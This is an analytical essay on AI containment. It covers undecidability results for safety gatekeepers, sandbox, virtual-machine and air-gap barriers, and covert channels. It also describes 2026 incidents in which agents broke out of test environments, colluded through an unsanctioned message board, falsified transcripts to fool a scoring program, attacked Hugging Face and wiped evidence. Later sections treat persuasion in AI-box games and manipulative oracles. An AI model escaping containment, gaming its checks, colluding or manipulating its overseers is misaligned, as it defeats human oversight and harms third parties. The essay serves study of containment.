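Pérez-Acle proves that a gatekeeper can meet this standard and always reach a verdict if and only if some such A has a membership test that always finishes. The original impossibility result still holds if O includes every harmless program, but a more limited O can make the task trivial. For example, a gatekeeper that only has to admit two-instruction programs that load a number and return it can recognise them by their form.

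Working systems already use such lists. The Linux kernel's eBPF verifier admits an extension to the operating system only if it can prove the extension safe. Proof-carrying code requires each program to come with its own proof of safety. Both methods refuse some safe programs because nobody has supplied a proof that the checker accepts.

A crude list can refuse many harmless machines. Pérez-Acle examined every possible machine of a certain simple type with three, four and five states. The simplest lists never admitted a harmful machine, but as the machines grew, the share of harmless ones they admitted fell from 71.9% to 47.3% under the forbidden-operation rule and from 35.3% to 10.9% under confidentiality. Exact sorting is possible for machines this small, so these losses come from the crudeness of the lists, not from a mathematical limit. Better methods, applied to all 483,641 valid programs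 of up to four instructions, settled 98.2% of cases under the forbidden-operation rule without a mistake. Under confidentiality, they settled 42.6% of the cases with a known answer.

### Random programs and hostile ones

Pérez-Acle also generated 2.2 million random programs of 4 to 24 instructions to measure how often a short trial run gives the wrong answer. Of these, 1.6% were unsafe, and most of those performed the forbidden operation within a few steps. Among the unsafe programs with 24 instructions, 8-step trials missed 30.2%, 16-step trials missed 2.9%, and 32-step trials missed 0.2%. In the whole sample, 64-step trials missed two programs, and trials of 128 steps or more missed none.

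One kind of error persisted however long the trial ran. The confidentiality test still wrongly refused up to 0.37% of the harmless programs of a given length. In the longest trials, each wrongly refused program published the same endless sequence in both runs but at different speeds, so one run was always ahead when the trial stopped.

Pérez-Acle concludes that the obstruction is "adversarial rather than typical". But random programs are a poor guide to useful software, even when nobody is hostile. A random program of a couple of dozen instructions tends to act immediately or never, while an ordinary calendar program may wait months before it acts. Pérez-Acle makes no estimate for deployed AI agents.

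A capable AI could certainly write hostile programs. Pérez-Acle's method turns any gatekeeper's code into a program, only a few hundred characters long, that defeats that gatekeeper. An AI without access to the gatekeeper's code could still delay an action until after a trial run. A gatekeeper that approves whatever passes a short trial is therefore much less reliable than the random sample suggests.

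Hostile programs get past gatekeepers that admit whatever they haven't ruled out, but a sound gatekeeper admits only programs it can certify, so it refuses q. An AI that wants its programs to run therefore has a reason to write ones that the gatekeeper can certify, whether its aims are good or bad. But an AI that cannot break the gatekeeper's rule may still find a kind of harm that the rule doesn't cover.

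### Systems built to halt

Some researchers would avoid undecidability by restricting the AI's design. Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025), in *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*, note that a neural network with a fixed number of layers always finishes its calculation. If each input is L bits long, a checker could in principle try all 2ᴸ possible inputs and compare every output with a "judge", a function that defines which outputs are acceptable. The alignment question then has a computable answer, although Melo and colleagues accept that finding it this way is impractical. A question of 100 characters, at eight bits each, allows more than 10²⁴⁰ possible inputs.

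Their more practical proposal is a filter. The judge checks each output while the system is in use, and if it rejects one, the filter substitutes a stock answer that the judge accepts. The combined system always satisfies the judge, but it is somewhat slower and less accurate. The value of the guarantee depends on the quality of the judge, and Melo and colleagues assume that somebody has already defined acceptable outputs correctly. They call producing that definition the main difficulty in practice.

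They also acknowledge that agents reopen the problem, because a language model stops after a set number of steps but an agent may keep calling it forever. Their remedy is a counter that eventually forces the whole agent into a final state. They suggest limits on the order of 2⁸⁰, which they call tractable, but a machine checking a billion cases a second would take about 38 million years to check that many. Halting makes it possible to determine whether a system is aligned but, as they point out, does not make it aligned.

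Jose Pascual Gumbau Mezquita responds to them in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*. Gumbau accepts that exhaustive search can in principle settle whether one fixed, finite system is safe. But a system that modifies itself may become a different finite system, so Gumbau wants the guarantee to cover every finite configuration it might become. A theorem Boris Trakhtenbrot published in 1950 makes this impossible in general. It shows that no algorithm can list all the logical statements that are true in every finite structure, let alone decide whether a given statement is one of them.

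However, a laboratory doesn't need a guarantee that covers every finite structure, because its hardware has a fixed size. Gumbau's objection is strongest when the system can rewrite the parts that make it halt. A counter on separate hardware can preserve the halting guarantee even if the software modifies itself, but only if the software is contained so that it cannot reach the counter. This guarantee doesn't cover whether the system's outputs remain acceptable.

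### Systems that rewrite themselves

Gumbau's main theorem concerns rules that take a program and produce its next version. If such a rule turns at least one safe program into an unsafe one and meets some technical conditions, no algorithm can determine for every program whether its next version will keep its current status as safe or unsafe. The proof applies Rice's theorem to this property. Gumbau infers that lasting safety can be certified only for a system that has stopped changing what it computes.

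This inference goes too far, as a small example shows. In it, a program is safe if it answers with a number from 0 to 10. The rule Φ changes a program that answers 0 into one that answers 1, a program that answers 1 into one that answers 0, and a program with any other answer into one that answers 11. A program that never answers still never answers after Φ is applied. Gumbau's theorem applies to Φ because Φ makes a program that answers 5 unsafe. But a program that starts by answering 0 will alternate between 0 and 1 forever, so it provably stays safe even though it never stops changing. Gumbau's theorem, like Rice's, therefore leaves room for proofs about individual programs.

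Gumbau also allows an exception. If designers limit Φ to a small, fixed set of permitted changes, the theorem may no longer apply, although the system loses some capacity to improve itself. This is one of several restrictions whose costs Gumbau sets out:

| Restriction | How it works | What it gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Shielding | A monitor with a simple rule language blocks forbidden actions | Decisions that the language cannot express, and some self-improvement |
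| Proof-carrying code | The system proves each action safe, and stops for a new check after changing itself | Safe actions whose proofs are too complex, and continuous operation |
| Limited planning | The system looks only a set number of steps ahead | Foresight about long-term consequences |
| Boxing | The system answers questions but has no outside network or machinery to act with | Most of its direct influence on the world |
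| Supervision by other advanced AIs | Each AI checks the one below it | Nothing in the supervised system, but the top supervisor remains uncertified |

Gumbau thinks the last arrangement fails because a supervisor able to audit a general AI would itself be a general AI, with the same problem. Proof-carrying code may avoid this because checking a proof takes much less ability than finding one. A simple, fixed checker can therefore vet a far more capable system, as long as the checker refuses anything without a proof.

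The conclusion that only "narrow" AI can have lasting certification also depends on unusual definitions of "narrow" and "general". Gumbau calls a system general if it can express any computation and modify itself without restriction, so a system that stops changing is by definition no longer general. In ordinary use, a general system is one that can do many kinds of task. Under Gumbau's definition, a useless program could count as general if it rewrote itself without limit, while a language model that can draft contracts, write software and prove theorems would count as narrow if nothing about it changed after training.

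Like Gumbau, *Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI as a contingent solution* links generality to formal expressiveness. It assumes that general AI must be a "sufficiently expressive" formal system and derives unpredictable behaviour from that. Current practice is more varied. According to the survey *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* (2026), many systems adapt in lasting ways without necessarily modifying the procedures by which they update. Others go further, including a coding agent that revises the code organising its own work. Freezing such systems would remove a useful ability, even if the frozen versions were not considered narrow.

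Developers could also check each new version before switching to it. A system can write its successor's code without running it, so the old version can stay in service while a gatekeeper examines the new one. Gumbau's objection that the check comes too late applies only if the new version is already running. The Gödel machine, a design that Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed in 2003, builds a similar check into the system. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (2026) describes the machine as rewriting its code only after proving that the change raises expected utility, a measure of how well it meets its goals. For containment, overseers would also have to require a proof of safety.

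*Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems* (2026) sets two conditions for a gatekeeper that reviews an endless series of proposed changes. Its chances of accepting an unsafe change must add up to a finite total, while its chances of accepting a good one must add up without limit. A constant 1% risk at each step fails the first condition, but a risk that starts at 1% and halves each time adds up to only 2%. Refusing every change meets the first condition and fails the second. The paper proves that meeting both is impossible in some cases and constructs gatekeepers that do so in others. A gatekeeper that requires a valid proof of safety meets the first condition because it never accepts an unsafe change. The system then keeps improving only if it keeps finding good changes that it can prove safe.

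## Whether real containers hold

A gatekeeper can reject every program that contains an instruction to open a network connection, and a proof can establish that it never lets one through. But the proof holds only if the computer does exactly what its instructions specify. Real computers run faulty software on hardware that sometimes behaves in undocumented ways, and people plug in cables and change settings. How well containers work is therefore also an engineering question, and much of the evidence comes from the failures of 2026.

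### Six requirements

Babcock, Kramár and Yampolskiy (2016), in *The AGI Containment Problem*, set out what a container must do if researchers are to test an artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that can match people at most intellectual tasks, without knowing its abilities or aims. Ideally, the system would behave like a mathematical function. Its output would depend only on the input that its developers gave it, and computing the output would change nothing else. The six requirements deal with ways in which a real system could depart from this ideal:

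1. Nothing enters or leaves except through channels the developers know about. This excludes an internet connection, but also radio interference from the circuits, deleted files that are still readable on a disk, and anything that the system stores in one test and reads in the next.
2. Logs and debugging tools show what the system really computed, and the system has no direct control over them.
3. Automatic checks shut the system down if it misbehaves, and the system can neither remove these checks nor study them in detail.
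4. Researchers can repeat a run with the same inputs and get the same result, so that they can investigate anything odd.
5. Researchers can restore the hardware to its original state after a test. The system must therefore never be able to rewrite firmware, the software built into devices such as disks.
6. Experiments that share hardware or run at the same time cannot communicate with each other.

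When most people think of a box, they think of the first requirement. Several of the others matter because researchers need results they can trust. Researchers learn whether a new system is dangerous mainly by testing it, but a dangerous system might interfere with the test, so they need a good container before they know whether the system is dangerous.

A system could escape its container without being hostile. Babcock and colleagues imagine an AGI that plays a Super Mario game and whose only goal is a high score. It would treat programming errors in the game as part of its world and use them to score more, as some human players do. If further errors gave it access to the computer running the game, and its score rose again, it could end up controlling a server without ever having a goal beyond the game. Babcock and colleagues also predict that systems that know they are in a test will tend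 to aim to pass it, and to take control of the test environment if they can.

In 2016 no available software met all six requirements. Babcock and colleagues believed that engineers could build a container that did, mostly from existing techniques, but said it should hold even if the system inside turned out to be much more intelligent than its developers expected. The container would supply only the mechanism, so developers would still have to decide who could communicate with the system, and a clever system might persuade those people to release it.

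### Four kinds of barrier

The innermost barrier is the programming language. In principle, a program with no networking instructions can't open a connection, however capable it is. But much software uses languages such as C++, in which common mistakes can let a program overwrite memory it should not touch. Once that happens, the program's text no longer determines what it does. Languages such as Rust and Haskell prevent most of these mistakes, but programs written in them usually rely on older components that lack the same protection. No language can guarantee that the memory chips work, either.

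The next barrier is the operating-system sandbox, which software developers use to run programs they don't trust. Security researchers also use sandboxes to observe suspicious software (Krzyzanowski, 2020, *Application Sandboxing*). The developer lists the files and other resources that a program may use, and the operating system blocks access to everything else. The sandbox holds only if the kernel, the core of the operating system, enforces that list correctly. Kernels are large, and people keep finding flaws in them.

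A virtual machine goes further by imitating a whole computer, including its operating system. A program that takes over this inner operating system still controls only the imitation, not the real machine's firmware or other programs. But the imitation is itself complicated software with errors. In 2016, Babcock and colleagues were also concerned about graphics processors, the chips that do most of the calculation for modern AI, because they shared memory with the real machine but lacked the protections of ordinary processors.

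The last barrier is an air gap, the physical disconnection of the computer from outside networks. The system then can't reach the internet by exploiting flaws in network software. However, developers may reconnect the machine to get around a technical problem, and its circuits give off radio waves that could carry a signal. Shielding can block these waves, but it is mainly for military use. An air gap also does little to meet the other five requirements, because a disconnected system could still falsify its logs or alter the hardware it runs on.

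In their 2017 guidelines, Babcock and colleagues reported that a critical flaw had been discovered within the previous two years in every major sandbox and virtual-machine product they looked at. They thought people could probably find and fix every flaw that humans are able to find. But they saw no reason to expect any of the products to withstand a system more intelligent than people, so they wanted to combine several different barriers.

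*How we contain Claude across products*, Anthropic's 2026 account of two years of running AI agents (systems that carry out tasks by using software tools), reports that its standard sandboxing and virtual-machine software was dependable. However, a filter for outgoing connections that Anthropic's own engineers had written failed. Anthropic attributes the difference to testing, since well-funded attackers have been testing the standard tools since long before AI agents existed, whereas hardly anyone has tested a newly written component. A developer who adds new components to a good container can therefore weaken it.

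### Channels that nobody designed

Suppose two flats share a water pipe. When one tenant runs a tap, the pressure drops in the other's flat, so the two could exchange messages in Morse code. Locking the doors would not stop this. Lampson called a pathway like this, which was never meant to carry messages, a covert channel.

Programs on the same computer share a processor, memory and power supply, and one program can leak information to another through any of these. Engineers can give each program its own hardware or, as Lampson proposed, fix in advance how much of the shared hardware each program uses. With either method, they can close only the channels that someone has thought of.

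A covert channel also needs a receiver. A neighbour learns nothing from the pressure in the pipe unless they are watching for it, so the channel is most useful to an AI that has an accomplice outside, or another copy of itself. Laboratories often run thousands of copies of a model at once, so the sixth requirement matters more in practice than it might seem to.

Data can also escape through permitted channels. Anthropic's desktop product Claude Cowork ran inside a virtual machine and could contact only approved addresses, including Anthropic's own online service. An outsider reported that an attacker could use this connection to obtain a user's files. "The sandbox worked perfectly, and yet the data was exfiltrated," Anthropic writes. Approving an address also approved everything that anyone could do there, although Anthropic's engineers had thought of the list as a set of safe destinations.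 They have since restricted which requests can pass.

### What a proof about a container could establish

Formal verification could remove errors in the container's own software, which are one source of failure. Engineers might prove, for example, that a program in one compartment can never write to another compartment's memory. The proof would cover any program run there, however intelligent.

Such proofs exist for small systems. In 2009 an Australian team finished a proof that seL4, a kernel of about 8,700 lines of code, does what its specification requires. A 2013 proof showed that a suitably configured seL4 stops information from passing between compartments through storage, but it did not cover leaks through timing. By comparison, Linux, which runs most large AI systems, has tens of millions of lines. The labour of writing proofs may become less of an obstacle now that AI models can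 produce computer-checked proofs millions of lines long.

The harder problem is that every such proof starts from a description of the hardware. In January 2018, researchers disclosed Spectre and Meltdown, two groups of processor flaws that let programs read data they should not have been able to read. The flaws arose from side effects of work that processors do in advance to save time. The usual descriptions of a processor left out these side effects, so a proof based on those descriptions could be valid and still not apply to the real machine.

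A proof may also assume something about people, for instance that somebody reviews each request before the container grants it. Anthropic asked users of its programming agent, Claude Code, to approve the agent's actions one at a time, and they approved about 93% of the requests. People paid less attention to each request as they saw more of them. Anthropic then added a sandbox where the agent could work without asking, and the number of requests fell by 84%. This made the container depend less on people's attention, but somebody still has to choose the sandbox's settings.

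A verified container would therefore guarantee that nothing gets out without authorisation, but only if the hardware matches its description and the operators behave as expected. An AI trying to get out would have reason to look for a false assumption rather than attack the proof.

### The failures of 2026

In April 2026, Anthropic reported that an early internal version of its model Claude Mythos Preview had left its test environment after a tester told it to try, and had emailed a researcher. The test computer had no access to the systems that held the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, so this version could not have taken a copy of itself. Because the model was following instructions, the episode is evidence of its ability to escape more than its inclination to do so. But Anthropic also says that Claude models have left sandboxes without being told to, in order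 to finish a task. It judged that Mythos Preview could do too much damage to release that April.

The July attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, involved agents that nobody had told to leave their test environment. OpenAI was testing tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a set of tasks in which an agent must exploit a given software flaw. It meant to isolate the agents from one another. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, found in its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 1,200 agents nevertheless used an unsanctioned message board to exchange more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week. About 700 of them joined the attack.

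Some of the tasks were impossible by mistake, and many of the agents given them looked for a way to cheat. Within hours they had worked out the answers the scoring program required. But they expected the program to also check how they had got those answers, so they set out to deceive or alter it. METR concludes that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring program worked, not to steal answers. As far as METR understands, OpenAI had never implemented the check, so the agents could have cheated successfully without attacking anyone.

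METR's investigators spent six days at OpenAI and had about 1,300 transcripts to examine. Their totals are approximate because they left much of the reading to AI agents that they describe as often unreliable, and because some of the activity was missing from their data. The motives of the agents under investigation are even less certain, although METR could read the reasoning those agents wrote down as they worked.

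METR did not examine how the agents first got out. Matthew Green, a cryptographer at Johns Hopkins University, summarises this in *Is sandboxing sufficient to contain rogue agents?* (Green, 2026). By his account, the agents were allowed one network connection, to a service that supplied software packages. They began looking for a way to the open internet around April and found one by late May. An OpenAI team saw an agent posting to a message board that month but did nothing until early July, when the agents' traffic crashed the package service. The team then rebuilt the service without fixing a flaw that had been public for weeks. By 19 July, agents had administrator rights on one of OpenAI's research clusters.

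In *Two Reports on the OpenAI-Hugging Face Attack*, Leech and Fraser (2026) emphasise that OpenAI missed all this for two months, even though the agents wrote in English or something close to it.

OpenAI's container failed at least four of the six requirements. The agents had an unintended channel to the internet, and they could communicate with each other. They could also tamper with the record, since METR found small falsifications in about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated. No check stopped the agents in time.

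Scientific American reported that agents attempting a cybersecurity challenge run that summer by the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, took unsanctioned actions on the open internet. An agent running Anthropic's Mythos 5 took most of these actions, and one running OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took a couple. According to Fortune (2026), agents created fake profiles, attacked service providers and then wiped the evidence. *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026), from the Institute for Security and Technology (IST), an American think tank, puts three of the summer's incidents at level 2 on its scale of loss of control.

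The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (December 2026) reports that the two OpenAI models took over Zero Energy, the institute's hardest simulated company network, in every run they completed. GPT-5.6 Sol had failed in every attempt. The designers gave the network stronger security than earlier ones and planted no way in, so the models had to find their own. In April, the best result had been Mythos Preview's success against a small, weakly defended network.

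The conditions favoured the attackers. The institute had disabled the models' safeguards against misuse. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) adds that no security team was watching and that a setup error gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start. The model succeeded in all 12 of its runs, and the quickest took 5 hours 18 minutes and about $50 of computing. Given these conditions, the result does not measure how often such attacks would succeed against a company with alert defenders. It does show that a network strengthened against one model may not withstand the next.

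### Breaking in, breaking out and escaping

News reports described many of these events as escapes. *Clarifying types of rogue AI activity* (Sourbut, 2026) distinguishes breaking in, breaking out, full escape and insider infiltration. An AI breaks in when it gains unauthorised access to somebody's computers, and breaks out when it leaves the environment that was supposed to confine it. Full escape would go further, with the AI running somewhere its developer could not shut it down. In insider infiltration, an AI would abuse a trusted position within an organisation. Sourbut writes that the first two have already happened, while the other two are hypothetical but perhaps not far off.

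Mythos Preview broke out in April. The OpenAI agents broke out of their container and then broke into Hugging Face, but they did not fully escape because they were still running on OpenAI's computers. The attack wound down after many of their runs ended on 12 July. In the institute's December test, the models broke into a simulated company, but they had no container to break out of.

The July container had failed by late May, well before the attack on Hugging Face, if it is judged by the guarantee that complete containment requires. It never failed by Barrett and Baum's standard, under which containment fails only if the AI gains enough power to dominate the world. OpenAI could still switch the agents off once it noticed them, but it took far too long to notice.

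Sourbut regards ordinary break-ins as damaging but largely manageable, because defenders find flaws and repair them. Hugging Face could recover from a break-in. A full escape would be harder to manage this way, because repairing the flaw would not bring the AI back. People could learn from the failures recorded in 2026, but that doesn't establish that later failures will be of the same kind.

### Loose containers and strict ones

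Some of the year's incidents are weak evidence of how strong containers can be. In *“The AI Escaped” Is Four Different Stories*, Miner (2026) separates the OpenAI case, in which agents exploited their container, from incidents in Anthropic's cybersecurity tests, and attributes the latter to misconfiguration. A commentator quoted in Fortune goes further, saying that Anthropic's agents "were just doing exactly what human beings told them to do". That may mean the agents didn't go rogue, but the containers were still inadequate, because a container should restrict what a system can do even when the people giving the orders make a mistake.

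In an exercise at Anthropic in February 2026, a researcher tricked an employee into giving Claude Code a harmful prompt that looked like routine work. Claude sent confidential login details to an outside address in 24 of 25 repetitions. Because the prompt came from its own user, Claude had no reason to treat it as an attack. Anthropic concludes that only limits on the files Claude could read and the connections it could make would have prevented this.

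The OpenAI case is harder to classify. Ignoring an early warning and leaving a known flaw in place were management failures that a more careful laboratory could have avoided. But Green writes that the agents first reached the internet through flaws that defenders did not yet know about, so installing every available patch would not have removed them. Cutting the one permitted connection would have put those flaws out of reach, but OpenAI had provided it so that the agents could get the software packages they needed for their work.

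The case also shows that agents in separate sandboxes can still influence each other. Green, quoted in Willison (2026), points out that the agents left instructions for each other in a shared package store, and that these instructions changed what the recipients did. He thinks a worm, a program that spreads from one machine to the next, could arise if personal AI agents come to share email and documents in the same way.

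Direct tests of strict configurations are scarce. Help Net Security's *AI agents escape significantly less once you close the door* (2026) describes one that used software containers, which are packaged programs that run in a restricted part of an operating system. Agents escaped from misconfigured containers, but none escaped from containers with hardened settings. The article's author works for Escape, the security company that sponsored it. Successful tests also can't rule out an undiscovered flaw.

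Tests of virtual machines went worse. *Repeated VM Escapes By GPT-5.6-Cyber Based Agents* (InfoQ, 2026) reports that GPT-5.6-Cyber, an OpenAI model for security work, repeatedly escaped ordinary virtual machines. Firecracker, a minimal virtual machine, provided some containment but still had flaws. In *Using a VM to Contain an AI Agent*, Schneier (2026) quotes the tester's conclusion that an off-the-shelf virtual machine is not enough for such an agent, partly because even harmless features, such as a display, add software that can fail. The results favour small containers with few features, but they don't show that these will hold against a more capable model. Even holding against such a model would fall well short of the standard that Babcock and colleagues set in 2016, and no test on existing models can confirm that a container meets that standard.

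Developers can also reduce how often a system tries to leave. In *Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren*, O’Rahilly and Kaviani (2026) gave Claude models routine tasks in deliberately weakened sandboxes with something useful outside. Recent models reached outside in a fifth to a third of cases, though they misused what they found far less often than earlier models did. Simple measures, such as describing the sandbox and its rules to the model, cut the rate of reaching outside by up to 96%. This is a large improvement for everyday products, but it doesn't guarantee that a system will stay inside.

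None of these failures began on a computer without a network connection, so they are the strongest evidence against connected containers and leave full isolation largely untested. Sourbut notes that even air-gapped systems are sometimes breached, given enough ingenuity or human help.

Stricter isolation can also make a system harder to monitor. Security teams at companies considering Claude Cowork asked why their monitoring software could not see inside it. The reason was that the virtual machine containing Claude also blocked that software. Anthropic now lets administrators retrieve activity records after the fact, but concedes that this is not the same as live monitoring. A laboratory that isolated its agents this tightly would need to build monitoring into the container from the start, or it might again learn of a problem only when something crashed.

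## What a contained system can usefully tell us

Suppose a container never failed and had a single opening, through which the system answered questions. According to premise 2 of the dilemma, a system far more capable than its overseers could still influence the world in ways they had not authorised, through its answers alone. How far this is true depends on the kind of answer.

### Oracles

*Thinking inside the box* (Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2012) examines whether people could control a superintelligence by making it an oracle, an AI that only answers questions. It concludes that an oracle might be safer than an unrestricted AI but could still be dangerous.

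A shorter companion paper, *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI*, gives two reasons why an oracle would be safer. First, without robots or a factory, it lacks many physical means of escape. Second, it is easier to agree on, because libertarians, communists and religious groups would disagree about which values an autonomous AI should pursue but could all accept the same description of a safe oracle, which stays in its box and answers accurately.

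An oracle is dangerous because people read its answers and act on them. It could work out what each reader most wants and offer it to them. It could design a technology with a harmful feature that nobody detects. Even if every answer were honest, the economy could come to depend on the oracle so heavily that people would not dare to switch it off.

The companion paper suggests ways to catch an oracle that lies. Overseers could ask only questions they could answer themselves, given enough time, and thoroughly check a random sample of the answers. If they checked a thousand answers and all were correct, they could be 95% confident that the oracle was wrong less than about 0.3% of the time. But if it told one lie in a million answers, checking a thousand of them would have only a one-in-a-thousand chance of finding it.

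Overseers could also ask several different oracles the same question. A lie would succeed only if all of them told it, which is unlikely if they cannot communicate. Isolation is hard to guarantee, as OpenAI's failure to isolate its agents in 2026 showed.

### The box experiments

Many people are confident that nothing a boxed AI said could persuade them to release it. In 2002 Yudkowsky began testing this in private text chats. He played the AI, and another person played a gatekeeper with sole power to release it. They talked for at least two hours. Yudkowsky offered the gatekeeper $10 in the first game and $20 in the second if the AI was still in its box at the end, but both gatekeepers released it.

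After the second game, Yudkowsky wrote a fuller set of rules. The gatekeeper has to keep talking, and the AI player decides the result of any test the gatekeeper runs within the story. If the gatekeeper demands a cure for cancer, the AI player can say it has provided one, and both players must treat the cure as real. The AI player can't offer real money, and tricking the gatekeeper into typing the words that release the AI doesn't count.

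Yudkowsky later played three games for higher stakes and won only one, according to the wiki article *AI-box experiment*. In *AI Box Experiment Update #3*, another player, Tuxedage, reports losing two games after an earlier win.

Yudkowsky's three wins in five games would be consistent with any underlying success rate from about 15% to 95%, even if the gatekeepers had been a random sample. But neither Yudkowsky nor Tuxedage chose gatekeepers at random. Yudkowsky adopted a policy of playing only against people who advocated boxing and could not imagine being persuaded, and Tuxedage accepted the highest bidders.

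The players also agreed to keep their conversations secret. Yudkowsky wanted this because anyone who read a transcript could decide that the argument would not have worked on them. But without transcripts, nobody else can judge whether the gatekeepers gave in to something that would also work on a person guarding a real AI. A gatekeeper in a game knows that nothing dangerous will get out, which makes it easier to give in. A superintelligence, however, might be far more persuasive than Yudkowsky. The success rate in the games could therefore be higher or lower than it would be with a real AI.

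Yudkowsky calls the results "strictly anecdotal evidence". They are a reason to distrust people who are certain they could not be persuaded, but they can't show how often real gatekeepers would fail. They also leave out part of premise 2, because under the rules a gatekeeper who accepts a complex blueprint from the AI has not lost, even though a real AI might escape that way.

Real overseers could refuse to hold a conversation at all. They could ask a question, accept a "yes" or "no", and end the session.

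### Counting the messages

Each yes-or-no answer doubles the number of possible messages, so k answers can carry any one of 2ᵏ messages. The number grows faster if each answer has more than two options.

| Output | Possible messages |
|---|---|
| One yes-or-no answer | 2 |
| 20 yes-or-no answers | 1,048,576 |
| 20 answers of "yes", "no" or "undetermined" | 3,486,784,401 |
| A page of 3,000 characters, at eight bits each | More than 10⁷²²⁴ |

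Most of those pages would be gibberish, but about 10⁹⁰³ would be ordinary English, based on the mathematician Claude Shannon's 1951 estimate that English carries roughly one bit per letter.

The number of possible messages limits how much harm an oracle can do by choosing among them. Suppose people will act on whichever of N messages they receive. If a machine picked the message at random, the chance of harm would be the average over all N. The worst message can be at most N times as likely to cause harm as the average, so a hostile oracle can raise the risk by at most a factor of N. That factor is two for a single yes-or-no answer, but for a page of text it is too large to offer any protection.

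Even a factor of two is little comfort if a random answer would already be dangerous. If a military command asked an oracle whether a radar signal was a missile attack, one false "yes" could start a war.

Shorter answers are also less useful. A chemist with a library of 1,048,576 compounds needs 20 yes-or-no answers to find the one most likely to treat a disease. With the same 20 answers, a hostile oracle could direct the chemist to the most poisonous compound in the library, which a random draw would almost never find. If the chemist wants a compound nobody has thought of, 20 answers are usually far too few to describe it.

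An oracle that answers 100 yes-or-no questions a day would give out as many bits in eight months as the page of text contains. It could not choose all of them freely, because people pick the questions and may notice false answers, but it could choose its answer whenever they were unable to check. Users can also defeat the limit themselves by asking, for each bit of a program they want, whether it is 1. A 1,000-byte program takes 8,000 questions.

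*Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI* recommends resetting the oracle after each run, which prevents some long-term plans. Identical copies might still reach the same plan independently. Overseers would also have to release every answer at a fixed time, because a delay that the oracle controlled would be a covert channel.

### Taking away the reward for manipulation

Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) argue in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles* that most oracles would have a motive to manipulate their users through the content of their answers. They propose two designs intended to remove that motive while still rewarding helpful answers.

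The first design deals with self-fulfilling predictions. Suppose an oracle is rewarded for accuracy, and someone asks it whether a bank will fail. If it answers yes, customers may read the answer and withdraw their money, causing the bank to fail. The oracle then earns its reward for a prediction that caused the failure.

Armstrong and O'Rourke's counterfactual oracle answers as if it expected nobody ever to read the answer. It works in three steps:

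1. The oracle gives its answer, and a random device decides whether anyone will see it.
2. In most cases people read the answer, and the oracle earns nothing.
3. Occasionally, perhaps one time in a hundred, the device hides the answer from everyone. A program later compares it with what happened and rewards the oracle for accuracy.

Let p be the probability that the device hides the answer, and let S(a, x) be the score for answer a when the outcome is x. The oracle's expected reward is p × E[S(a, x) | nobody reads a], where E is the average over possible outcomes. Since p is fixed, the oracle maximizes its expected reward by giving the answer that best predicts what happens if nobody reads it. It gains nothing by influencing readers, because it gets no reward when someone reads the answer.

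The prediction may therefore be wrong once people read it, which is sometimes what they want. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) points out that people who ask about future risks want predictions that will prevent themselves from coming true. A bank regulator, for example, wants to know whether a bank will fail if nobody gives a warning. But a government that wants to know what will happen after it publishes a forecast needs one that accounts for people reading it.

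The scoring program must also be able to score an answer that nobody has acted on. It can do this for a predicted share price, but not for a proposed new drug, because nobody will have made the drug. The score is also unreliable if people read the same prediction from another copy of the oracle or from a competitor's oracle.

Hiding answers can also do harm, since a hidden answer might have warned of a disaster. But if developers hide answers less often, the oracle gets fewer scores to learn from. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* describes a variant that hides answers only in the imaginary world the system uses for planning. Real users then see every answer, but developers have to make the system plan with a picture of the world that they know to be false.

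Armstrong and O'Rourke's second design, the low-bandwidth oracle, limits how much information each answer can carry, for example by making the oracle choose from a short list. People can read the answer, act on it and reward the oracle according to the result. The design suits some questions that the counterfactual oracle can't handle, such as which of ten existing drugs a hospital should test first. People have to write the list, because an oracle that wrote its own could send far more information, which would remove the protection. The oracle therefore can't propose an eleventh drug, however good. Even then, it might choose a drug for a side effect that only it foresaw.

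The counterfactual oracle is safe only if it aims to maximise its reward. Training a system with a reward doesn't guarantee that it will have that aim, and a system with other aims could use its answers to manipulate readers. Restricting a system to a short list of answers gives some protection whatever its aims, because its choice from ten options can be at most ten times as likely to cause harm as a random choice.

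### Answers that people can check

Overseers need to know less about a system's aims if they can check its answers without trusting it. Sarma and Hay (2017), in *Robust Computer Algebra, Theorem Proving, and Oracle AI*, saw mathematics as a promising place to start. They warned that an oracle might use hard-to-verify answers to carry out an intricate plan without its user's knowledge. They wanted to connect software that calculates mathematical answers with software that checks proofs.

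A formal proof breaks an argument into steps so basic that a computer can check each one. According to Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*, the idea is to "remove expertise and persuasion from the picture". This makes formal proofs attractive for containment, since persuasion is one of the main dangers of an oracle.

In October 2026 OpenAI published hundreds of new mathematical results from an unreleased model. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* says that many came with formal proofs written in Lean. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) counts 372 problems, out of about 4,000 that OpenAI gave the model, and reports that 42% of them have complete Lean proofs.

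OpenAI released these proofs to advance mathematics, and its announcement does not present them as a method of containment. The link is an inference. If a model can produce proofs that a computer can check, overseers could confine a similar model and let out only the result of the check:

1. People write a mathematical statement in Lean.
2. The contained system searches for a proof and sends any that it finds to a checker on a separate machine.
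3. The checker reports whether the proof is valid, then deletes it.

People then learn only whether the system has supplied a valid proof. If the checker works, the system can withhold a proof but can't get a false statement accepted. A mathematician still has to confirm that the formal statement matches the original problem, as SiliconANGLE (2026) notes. Nobody had done this for OpenAI's results when Leech and colleagues wrote, four days after the October release.

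A theorem's statement is often much shorter than its proof. One of the October results shows that the Riemann zeta function, which is closely connected to how the prime numbers are distributed, has no zeros with a real part above 7/8. The paper is 199 pages long, but the formal statement takes nine lines and uses the standard Lean library's definition of the function.

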